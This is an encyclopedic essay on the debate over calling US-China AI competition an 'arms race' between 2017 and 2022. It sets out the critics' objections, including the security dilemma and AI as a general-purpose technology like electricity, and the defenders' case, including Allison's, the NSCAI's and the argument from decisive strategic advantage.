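# Critiques of the nuclear arms race metaphor for AI competition, 2017–2022

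## How AI competition came to be called an arms race

Between 2017 and 2022, officials, journalists and some researchers described competition in artificial intelligence (AI), especially between the United States and China, as an arms race. Many of them had the Cold War in mind. Other researchers argued that the description was wrong, and several also thought it dangerous. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how much militaries were spending on AI, and partly about words, because people used "AI arms race" to refer to different competitions.

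An arms race, in the ordinary sense, is a rivalry in which two or more states increase their weapons or military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Britain and Germany raced to build warships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union later raced to build nuclear weapons. Scholars have stricter definitions, some with spending thresholds, but most people who hear the phrase think of something like those two cases.

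### How the phrase spread, 2015–2019

One of the best-known early uses of the term was in a warning, an open letter on autonomous weapons that AI and robotics researchers presented on 28 July 2015 at the opening of an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised the letter, and the idea came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). More than 1,000 researchers had signed by the launch, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The total later passed 34,000.

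The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) used the term "arms race" to try to prevent a race that, on its account, had not yet begun. It argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, the others would almost certainly follow. It also argued that because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no scarce or expensive materials, every significant army could mass-produce them, and they would in time reach terrorists, warlords and dictators. The letter said that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea" and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, citing the agreements against chemical and biological weapons as precedents.

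Two years later, China gave people in Washington a different reason to call AI competition an arms race. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made available in English within two weeks. China was to catch up with the advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Most of the plan concerns the economy and public services, including factories, hospitals, elder care, city management and courts, but it also covers national defence. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", sought a "first-mover advantage" for China, and wanted military and civilian researchers to share results with each other.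 It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, high-end chips and top talent.

Foreign attention focused on the date 2030. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the goal "attention-grabbing" and noted that China's big technology companies had invested in AI well before the government set any targets. Others read the plan in military terms. *The Future of Destruction*, an article from the US defence information centre HDIAC, describes the plan and several Russian projects as a tug-of-war with "all of the hallmarks of a new arms race". John Kerry, a former US secretary of state, said that China had alarmed the United States by announcing its ambition. He traced the plan to a Google program's victory over the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, as Soo reported in *China declaring AI ambitions wasn’t wisest decision, it alarmed US, Kerry says*.

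The most quoted sentence of the period came six weeks after the plan, on 1 September 2017, when the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, gave an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region to mark the start of the school year. The organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) reports that he added that nobody should want to see a monopoly in AI, and promised that Russia, if it came to lead, would share its know-how with the whole world as it shared its nuclear technology. The speech was less of a threat than the one sentence suggests, though a reader may doubt the promise. The Congressional Research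 Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of the US Congress, quotes the sentence in its opening without the promise, between China's plan and the US National Defense Strategy of January 2018.

On 26 April 2017, three months before China's plan, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up the Pentagon's Project Maven with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to field software that could find objects in drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. Work's broader reason for creating the team was that the department had to "move much faster" on AI to keep its advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors.

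Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven, told a technology conference later that year, "We are in an AI arms race," according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He immediately added that the race was happening in industry, among the five big internet companies, though most people would take the phrase to mean a race with China or Russia. Cukor hoped that the software would let one analyst do the work of two or three, and did not expect AI to select targets in combat any time soon. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) describes how many people in the technology industry began to ask whether they should build software for war at all after Google employees learned of their company's part in Maven.

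By the spring of 2018, a senior official was using the phrase in the opposite sense from the 2015 letter. Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, complained that "there might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it," according to MIT Technology Review's *The US military desperately wants to weaponize AI* (2018). The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon official says America must join an arms race in weaponry* reports that he was calling for more serious work on both offensive and defensive weapons.

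The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy has the same urgency. Its public summary came out in February 2019, a day after President Trump signed an executive order on AI that did not name China, as Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted. In the summary, the Department of Defense named both China and Russia, and warned that their military investments in AI threatened to erode American advantages and to "destabilize the free and open international order". The department argued that failing to adopt AI would leave the United States with obsolete weapons, weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. Much of what it proposed was routine by comparison, such as predicting when parts will fail, managing stocks of spares and cutting paperwork.

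Newspapers and magazines picked up the phrase early. *Wired* ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" in September 2017, and the *Wall Street Journal* followed with "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018. In July 2019, The Intercept mocked an article that asked whether America was "ceding the future of AI to China" and compared the moment to the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The Intercept complained that such pieces were as alarming as possible but meant very little.

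From there the phrase passed into a presidential campaign. At the Democratic debate of 20 November 2019, the entrepreneur Andrew Yang said that the United States might already be "losing the AI arms race" to its Chinese rival. As evidence, he said that China had more data and that its government was subsidising AI with billions of dollars, according to VentureBeat's *Buttigieg and Yang say AI is essential to U.S. national security*. Pete Buttigieg, then a mayor, raised AI while answering a question about the Pentagon's budget. He said that if America fell behind in AI, its most expensive new ships would become "bigger targets", according to Euronews' *Democratic debate transcript, November 20, 2019* (2019). Earlier that month, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it, had delivered an interim report in which China came up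 more than 50 times.

Six months earlier, Yang had used the same words as a warning. In May 2019 he told VentureBeat (2019) that the country should try to avoid an AI arms race with China, and that the best way to do so was to stay among the leaders. The two positions are compatible, since a person could believe that falling behind was the surest way to end up in a race. This makes it hard to sort speakers into those who feared a race and those who wanted to win one. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a related observation in the *Texas National Security Review*. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) wrote that the "AI arms race" had become a catchphrase for both critics and proponents of military AI.

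### Terms that the dispute relies on

In a *security dilemma*, one state's efforts to make itself safer make another state less safe, and the other state responds. Scharre, who takes the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives an example from the First World War. German interest in chemical weapons grew partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Gas then added to the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either army much of an advantage. Scharre thinks the term fits military AI better than "arms race" does because a security dilemma does not require a surge in spending.

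A contest is *zero-sum* when whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two countries fight over a border province. Calling AI a race that one country will win treats it as closer to zero-sum. That is open to question, because if Chinese researchers publish a better way of finding tumours on a scan, American patients can benefit too. Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* that a government that believes itself in an arms race will be far slower to share data and software, even for work on disaster relief or pandemics.

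A *general-purpose technology* is used across the whole economy and improves many other products and processes. Electricity is the usual example. People don't generally call it a weapon, even though it powered arms factories as well as streetlights and looms.

### Three different races

"AI race" can mean a race between armed forces for autonomous weapons. The 2015 signatories meant this, and Griffin more or less did too. The feared result is a world of cheap killing machines, or of wars that move too fast for people to control.

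The term can also mean a race between economies to adopt AI, which is the subject of most of China's 2017 plan. Scharre denies that there is an arms race but grants that countries may be in a race of this kind, and he uses the industrial revolution to show what is at stake. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and European states turned that wealth into military power. So a country can lose heavily in such a race even if no rival builds unusual weapons. But the loss takes decades, and slower countries can still adopt the technology after the faster ones have it.

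Another possible race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Meyer connected Putin's remark with a fear voiced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They feared that AI might become superhuman so quickly that the leading project would leave every competitor far behind, giving enormous power to whoever had built the system, or to the system itself. Such a race could be "won" in something close to the literal sense. But not everyone who spoke of an arms race meant a race to AGI. Crispin Rovere, who defended the phrase in 2020 in The National Interest's *Explained*, expected AGI to arrive eventually, perhaps in 30 years or perhaps in 200, and said that by the arms race he meant only the steady refinement of existing technology.

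Speakers switched between these meanings, often within a sentence. Yang's evidence in the debate was about data and subsidies, which bear on the race between economies, but he gave that race a military name. We can't infer much about whether China's army is building up unusually fast from its heavy spending on AI for hospitals and factories, and we can't infer from either whether anyone is close to AGI.

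### What the nuclear comparison brings with it

People who said "arms race" in these years were often thinking of the nuclear one. The comparison was common enough that John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, addressed it in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, his introduction to a 2019 issue on AI. He judged it misleading on many fronts, but it has lasted. The title of OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction*, a brief on the combat drones that China paraded in Beijing in September 2025, puns on the Cold War doctrine of "mutual assured destruction".

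Comparing AI competition to the nuclear arms race brings in several assumptions. The nuclear race centred on two superpowers, whereas more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes by April 2019 and private companies did most of the investing. Spy satellites and inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but Scharre observes that AI systems are not easily counted. The nuclear race also had a clear winner, at least at first, because in 1945 only one country had the bomb. Pascal and Hwang looked for an equivalent in AI, which covers everything from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies, and found no clear sense in which a nation might "win" at it.

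Deterrence is harder to apply to AI. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, having more weapons mattered less, and fear of retaliation did much to keep both from attacking. Nobody had shown that a lead in AI would work the same way.

The Cold War also produced treaties, which capped the number of launchers because each side could check the other's total. This part of the comparison appealed to people who otherwise disliked it. Pascal and Hwang rejected the arms race frame but used Cold War arms control talks as a model for official discussions with China and Russia about AI safety and the use of AI in nuclear command.

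### The objections and who made them

Few of the critics thought China harmless. Pascal and Hwang wrote of its "aggressive pursuit" of military AI. The cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak, whom Mecklin quotes, did not consider AI competition an arms race in itself, but feared that Chinese dominance of the technology would threaten free expression and democratic government. Elsa Kania, in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), considered it obvious that the great powers were competing in military AI. These writers disputed the term "arms race" and the policies that might follow from it.

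Critics of the metaphor came to raise three objections. One is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, so "arms race" misdescribes the competition. The political scientist Michael Horowitz provided much of the scholarly basis for this view in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), and Scharre and the Cambridge researcher Heather Roff used it to argue against the metaphor.

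Roff and Scharre also argued that describing AI competition as a race could create one. Roff worried that governments that saw the competition in military terms would adopt policies that intensified the rivalry and made actual conflict more likely. In the 2019 Foreign Affairs essay *Killer Apps*, Scharre wrote that the danger lay in the perception of a race, which could push every country to rush unsafe AI systems into use.

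Haydn Belfield, another Cambridge researcher, drew the remaining objection from nuclear history in 2022. American scientists had hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and American officials later built missiles because they feared a Soviet lead. Belfield argued that both groups had badly overestimated their rival's progress.

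## The case for calling it an arms race

Most people who called AI competition an arms race spent little time defending the phrase. "Race" was the obvious word for their argument that China could overtake the United States in AI, that the consequences would be grave, and that Americans had not noticed.

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the case at length in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, a 2019 essay in The National Interest. He developed it with a technology leader who asked to remain anonymous, but Harvard's publications page credits the argument, in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, to Allison and Eric Schmidt. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was then chairing the NSCAI. He therefore had a part in two of the best-known statements of the case, the essay and the commission's final report of 2021.

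Those who call AI competition an arms race argue, roughly, that AI will do much to decide which countries are rich and which win wars. They say that China's government has declared its aim to lead in AI and can direct Chinese companies to help its army. They also argue that a country that gets ahead will tend to get further ahead, and that democracies are slow to act until they feel threatened. They conclude that calling the competition a race describes it correctly and pushes Americans to respond.

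### Why AI would decide military and economic power

Allison expected AI to change business and national security over the next two decades as much as semiconductors, computers and the web had over the previous 25 years. He thought its main advantage in war would be speed. Strategists describe air combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot who completes the cycle sooner can move away before the enemy's missile arrives. Software can complete it many times faster than a person, so Allison concluded that it would become irresponsible to send a pilot into battle without an AI co-pilot. He quoted Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, who had told an NSCAI conference that the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years".

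The leading country would also be the first to learn which weapons AI had made obsolete. Germany led in developing submarines before the First World War. British admirals, who had spent heavily on surface warships, grasped the danger only in 1914, when a single German submarine sank three of their cruisers in one morning. In an essay in The National Interest, Allison asks whether drone swarms could do the same to aircraft carriers at a thousandth of the cost.

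Crispin Rovere agreed with Allison's essay but thought it had left out why so much depended on AI. To him, mass surveillance and better cockpit displays only improved on what governments already had. In his own article for The National Interest, he argued that AI matters so much because it can out-think people, and he used games to explain this.

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players, like the sides in a war, have to act on incomplete information. Rovere used rock, paper, scissors to show what a player can do without knowing the opponent's next move. Choosing each option at random a third of the time guarantees an average result of zero, even against someone who always throws rock. A player who always throws paper would beat that opponent every round. A strong player therefore has to find and exploit the other side's habits without becoming predictable.

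Machines had recently become very good at both kinds of game. Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A later system, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo 100–0. Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and another program, Pluribus, then beat several at once. Rovere believed that the global balance of power depended on this kind of ability, and that it would help the winner of the AI race in every conflict.

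### China's intentions and abilities

Defenders of the race framing took China's 2017 plan seriously as a statement of intent. Xi Jinping repeated its themes at a Communist Party congress that October and at a Politburo study session, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. The analyst Gregory Allen visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. He concluded in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that Chinese leaders considered a leading position in AI critical to future military and economic power.

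The Chinese government also had more control over its companies than Washington had over American ones. Under China's policy of *military-civil fusion*, civilian firms and the armed forces are supposed to share technology. Brookings notes that Chinese officials talked of using the policy to wear down America's advantage, which added to American unease. Allison wrote that Xi had designated five companies as national champions in AI, and that the party had given four facial recognition firms access to its database of more than 1.4 billion photographs of citizens. American technology companies were often wary of working with the Pentagon.

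Allison thought AI could make both China and the United States richer and their armies stronger, but that the Communist Party had a further motive that no democracy shared. Governing 1.4 billion people from the centre is extremely hard, and many Americans had assumed since the fall of the Soviet Union that such governments would eventually fail. AI might let the party watch and manage the population well enough to stay in power.

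On China's progress, Allison rejected the usual description of the country as a "near-peer" and called it a "full-spectrum peer competitor". He compared the two countries' products, investment, research, competition results, talent and national policies:

- WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, against 22 million for Apple Pay in the United States.
- Of every ten dollars of venture capital invested in AI in 2018, five went to Chinese start-ups and four to American ones.
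- China graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year, against 65,000 in the United States.
- The drone maker DJI had 70 percent of the global market and had been a major supplier to the US Army until 2017.
- China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 116.

He forecast that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. The NSCAI took a similar view of China's position. In its final report, it called China an AI peer and said that the United States "must win the AI competition", according to The Washington Times (2021).

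### Why a lead might grow

Falling behind for a few years matters more when it is hard to catch up, and Allison argued that digital markets tend to make it hard. A payment app becomes more useful to each user as more people join, and it also collects more data. The company can use the data to judge who will repay a loan or what a customer wants to buy, and the better service attracts more users. A company that dominates one market in this way has a head start when it enters the next.

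Allison saw a similar loop in Chinese politics, in which AI strengthens the party's control and that control lets the party collect more data and give more help to AI companies.

Some of these loops favoured the United States. American companies already ran many of the world's largest platforms, and Facebook alone had 2.4 billion users. Allison thought China would have the advantage if progress over the next decade came mostly from applying known methods, which required large amounts of data and cheap labour to prepare it. The United States would have the advantage if progress came from new breakthroughs, because half of the best researchers worked for American companies and the country could recruit from around the world.

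### Why defenders wanted people to feel urgency

Allison's first piece of advice was that Americans "must wake up to the challenge". He compared AI to a marathon, in which people run faster than they do alone, and described competition as good in itself.

The case for the arms race metaphor drew on the example of Sputnik. Scola and Savage (2019) recalled in *'We are being outspent. We are being outpaced'*, the article that The Intercept mocked, that the shock of Sputnik had galvanised the American government, which created NASA and put people on the moon. Allison thought China had already had such a shock when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. On this view, the United States needed one too, preferably before it suffered a serious loss.

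Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, wrote in *Wired* in 2020 that the country had to "wake up fast" and that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it", as Scharre quotes him in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Much of Roper's article was about the Pentagon's own failings, including that its people had smartphones at home but outdated, poorly connected systems at work. He described a recent test in which the military linked 40 systems, from satellites to howitzers, and used AI to help shoot down a cruise missile. The weapons and software had taken seven years to bring together, partly because the Pentagon lacked the digital infrastructure to connect them. For an official in Roper's position, talk of a race was a way to get a slow organisation to act. Scharre disliked the effect of such talk but thought the motive understandable.

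The NSCAI wanted action on a much larger scale. Its commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", a line the consultancy Booz Allen repeated in its response. The preface to the NSCAI's *Final Report* presents the recommendations as "a strategy for winning the AI era". The commissioners wanted the country to be "AI-ready by 2025", according to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*. They also proposed spending $40 billion on AI research and development, which they called a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They compared this spending to the building of the interstate highways in the 1950s.

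A person could also call the competition an arms race without wanting to win it. In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016), a reply to the campaign behind the 2015 open letter, Edward Geist argued that the race had begun and that a ban on autonomous weapons could not stop it. He added that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not involve choosing and attacking targets. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a program that only advises commanders, even if its mistakes were dangerous.

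Geist wanted AI researchers to build a "security culture", monitor new weapons technology, and hold unofficial talks, known as "Track II" diplomacy, with their counterparts abroad. These talks could help prepare for later arms control agreements. On this argument, denying that there was a race would make it harder to control.

### The argument from decisive strategic advantage

A stronger version of the argument holds that a country that falls behind in AI could lose its independence quite suddenly, rather than become poorer and weaker over years or decades. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that no rival can resist it. The Lowy Institute's *Is the Development of AI Really a 'Race'?* (2026) explains that Nick Bostrom popularised the term in writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A country with such a lead might be able to disable a rival's weapons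 and networks before the rival could respond.

People usually think this is possible because AI could speed up AI research. Suppose that one country is six months ahead of another. If AI doubles in capability every year in both countries, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six, the next three, and so on. After a little more than 23 months, the leader will have doubled its capability five times and reached 32 times its starting level. The follower will still be six months behind, but it will have doubled its capability only once, so the gap in capability will be much larger than it was at the start. Whether AI progress would accelerate like this, and for how long, is a separate question.

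This version is closer to the nuclear case because it gives the race something like a finish line. Pascal and Hwang found no clear sense in which a nation might "win" at AI in general, but a country that alone held an irresistible weapon would have won much as the United States did in 1945. The closest parallel is therefore the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, rather than the later missile competition.

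The idea reached Washington partly through people who had studied extreme risks from AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical account, names Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at the NSCAI. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some policymakers came to believe that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all of that is true, keeping China from building it first becomes the main aim of policy. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, which opposes a race, reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation in 2024. Supporters of such a programme, among them the former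 OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wanted a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence first and use it to protect themselves from authoritarian governments.

Schmidt returned to the nuclear comparison in 2025. With the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, he urged the United States to treat advanced AI as a security priority on a par with the nuclear arms race, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* reports. They proposed a doctrine of "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power would refrain from seeking dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The 2019 essay had found no stalemate in AI like the one that mutual assured destruction produced, and the 2025 proposal was meant to create one.

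Others who accept that a decisive advantage is possible doubt that any such stalemate will hold. The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy*, from January 2026, argues that the first country to build AGI could keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, which would turn "a stalemate into a sprint". Each government would then have a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival could. The article calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology is dangerous but are more afraid of coming second. The argument is meant to explain why states would race, not to encourage them to.

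Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the other Lowy article that month, thought that whether AI was a race depended on two separate questions. The first was whether AI would become a "super weapon" more important than nuclear arms. The second was whether the United States and China were in a struggle for survival, as in the Second World War, or were competing for advantage, as in the Cold War.

### What the defenders granted

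Few of these writers thought racing was safe. Allison listed five questions about an unconstrained race that left him uneasy, including whether machines much smarter than people could lead to catastrophe. He was sceptical about that but did not dismiss it. He also recalled that in 1945 President Truman had asked Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to consider sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union. That effort failed, but Allison asked whether the United States and China should try something similar with military AI. He also praised the hotlines and treaties of the Cold War.

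He also pointed out that governments had led the discovery and development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies and universities were leading in AI, and the armed forces of both countries were "essentially playing catch-up".

The NSCAI devoted a chapter to autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) already included that chapter and another on how to establish "justified confidence" in AI systems. The commissioners thought that existing methods of testing military equipment were inadequate for AI, and that Russia and China would probably field systems that had been tested less than American ones. They urged talks with rivals and wanted the United States to warn that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident. They also wanted to work with allies on international standards for testing and using these weapons. Scharre, who rejected the term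 "arms race", presented the commission's approach as an example of how to compete while taking the risks seriously.

The commission was also wary of historical comparisons. In NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021), the commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy was not like the race to the moon, and that AI was "not even comparable" to electricity. They then called AI "a field of fields", Thomas Edison's description of electricity.

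Others who used the phrase had similar worries. Roper accepted that the United States would face greater safety and ethical difficulties than its rivals. Lori Esposito Murray wrote in *Pairing AI and nukes will lead to our autonomous doomsday* that the United States was "indisputably in an AI arms race" with China and Russia. Murray thought the greatest danger was that AI might help decide when to use nuclear weapons.

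### The factual claims behind the case

The defenders' case depends on claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- AI gives large military advantages, and skill at games or in commercial products carries over to war.
- China was close to the United States around 2020 and was on course to pass it.
- The Chinese government can turn the strength of its companies into military strength.
- Leads in AI grow, or at least last long enough for the leader to use them before others copy the technology.
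- Alarm makes democracies act sooner and more sensibly than they otherwise would.
- China's leaders would compete about as hard whatever Americans called the competition.

The argument from decisive strategic advantage requires AI progress to accelerate sharply and the leader to turn its advantage into military power before a nuclear-armed rival could copy it, sabotage it or threaten war. Specialists who accept that AGI may be coming disagree about this. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive abilities to more actors.

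A reader could accept all these claims and still object to the word "arms", because Allison's figures mostly cover payments, patents, graduates and investment. He gave no figure for either army's spending on AI.

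## The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon

Several critics of the arms race metaphor began by pointing out that AI is not a weapon. They compared it to electricity, the steam engine or the internal combustion engine. They concluded that competition in AI would involve many countries and companies, be mostly civilian, and have no finish line. Some also concluded that treaties like those that limited missiles would not work for AI.

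Not all of this follows from the comparison. Electricity is a useful test case because historians know what it did for armies and navies, including navies that were in an arms race at the time.

### How the critics made the argument

Michael Horowitz supplied the basic classification in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, which sorted technologies by purpose. Telephones connect people, missiles and bullets damage targets, and railways carry goods and passengers. Electricity has no single purpose and becomes part of many other technologies. Horowitz put AI in the same class as electricity and called it "the ultimate enabler". His example was image recognition, which performs the same underlying task whether it tags holiday photographs, identifies products in a shop, or finds objects in drone video for Project Maven.

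On this view, a lead in AI doesn't turn into military power by itself. Armed forces have to reorganise around the technology, and the country that invented it may do this badly. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could attack on its own.

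Horowitz thought that how long a country could keep a lead in AI would depend on where the important military uses came from. If armed forces could adapt commercial software, companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore might follow the leaders quickly. He thought this would resemble the rivalry among many countries over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century more than the space race between two governments. But some important uses, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle faster than people could, might have no commercial equivalent. The cost of computing might also exclude all but the richest states. Early adopters could then keep their lead, and the competition would narrow to powers such as the United States, China and Russia.

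Horowitz's paper supports the claim that AI is not a weapon, but it does not show that competition over AI will be mild. He expected security dilemmas whether the technology spread quickly or slowly. He also limited the paper to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, such as AlphaGo. He thought a contest between two countries might be a more pressing concern with AGI, but only if the first to build it gained a lasting reward, which he considered unlikely.

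A few weeks earlier, Elsa Kania had argued in Defense One that AI is not even a single technology. The term covers a range of techniques. Their likely military uses included defending computer networks, jamming enemy signals, analysing video and predicting when equipment would fail. A country could be ahead in some of these and behind in others. Kania also thought the military frame missed effects that might matter more to national security than weapons. Automation could put enough people out of work to destabilise a country, and the gains from AI could widen the gap between rich and poor nations.

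Heather Roff objected that the term "arms race" describes only the military part of AI competition. In an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Mecklin quotes, Roff described a competition in research, adoption and deployment across every sector of several economies, with warfare only one part of it.

Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang asked what the countries were supposed to be racing toward. They wrote in 2019 that AI was "not a strategic weapon" and that, for the foreseeable future, it would probably bring only incremental improvements to existing weapons, drones and battlefield awareness. They still thought American leadership in AI was imperative. By leadership they meant shaping the rules for the technology and spreading its benefits, as well as staying ahead in research.

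### How far the two countries' AI sectors overlapped

Justin Sherman, a fellow at the think tank New America, argued in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) that American and Chinese AI were connected, unlike the two sealed, secret programmes that the Cold War comparison suggests. Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms. American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, which would matter more as they put AI into robots and drones. The Chinese search company Baidu belonged to an American-based consortium on safe AI, and researchers from the two countries wrote papers together.

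Sherman wanted the United States to investigate more thefts of intellectual property and to impose sanctions on the Chinese organisations that profited. But he argued that a winner-takes-all view led to indiscriminate policies, such as the broad export controls on AI that the Trump administration had proposed. He quoted R. David Edelman of MIT, who thought that separating military from civilian uses of AI in export rules "may be impossible".

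Two countries can trade heavily during an arms race. Britain and Germany were major trading partners while they built battleships against each other. Sherman's evidence is more relevant to the harm a country does to itself by racing, because a government that tries to cut off its rival's access to AI will also deprive its own companies of money, parts and researchers. His examples also describe ties as they were in 2019, and governments can cut such ties.

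Other critics doubted that a lead in one use of AI would carry over to another. *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018), by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, reviewed a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected China to match or overtake the United States. Lee called China the "Saudi Arabia of data" because its huge online population produced so much of it. The reviewers replied that data, unlike oil, mostly helps with questions about the subject it covers. Records of what Chinese people read will help a company predict what they will read next, but nobody had explained how such records would change the balance between two armies.

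This objection is a good reply to Allison, who had counted users of payment apps as evidence in a contest for military power. Zwetsloot and colleagues had similar doubts about China's state-led projects. China had announced a $150 billion semiconductor fund, but they found that it had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while South Korea's Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

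Their point about data also shows that "general-purpose" in 2018 described the techniques, while each system that researchers built with them was usually narrow. For example, a program that recognised faces could not play Go or translate a letter.

### What electricity did to armies

Many people called AI "the new electricity" without developing the comparison. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity affected armed forces from the late nineteenth century to the Second World War, and used their findings to make predictions about AI.

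The definition of a general-purpose technology comes from economists, who look for three traits. First, the technology can keep improving for a long time. Second, it spreads across industries and across kinds of task. Screws meet only the first half of this condition, because nearly every industry uses them but always to fasten things together. Third, most of the benefit comes when people redesign other things around the technology. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor instead of driving them all from one central engine.

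Ding and Dafoe expected a technology with these traits to affect armed forces broadly, indirectly and late. Electricity affected them broadly. The French used searchlights against the Prussians during the siege of Paris. Telegraphs helped the Prussian army mobilise quickly in 1870. By 1914 about half the British battle fleet had a system that let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's main guns together. In the First World War, British listeners tracked German submarines by their radio signals and broke German diplomatic codes.

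Very few people foresaw how electricity would change warfare. Many expected it to produce a weapon that would win wars by itself. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch, and a magazine in 1911 described a war in 1950 fought with waves of electricity that burned everything for hundreds of miles. Even the American naval officer Bradley Fiske, who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about rumours of a German death ray. He replied that radio waves looked more promising for detecting things than for destroying them, and radar became one of the most important technologies of the Second World War.

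The indirect effect came through factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, and they made mass production much easier. Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the outbreak of war in 1914, and by 1918 its factories were making 30,000 a year. Electricity was not the only cause, since a country at war would have built more planes anyway, but the factories could not have grown so fast with steam engines and belts.

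The effect also came late. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but American manufacturing did not see the full gain until the 1920s. Armed forces were slow to adopt radio too. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to absorb it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their ships.

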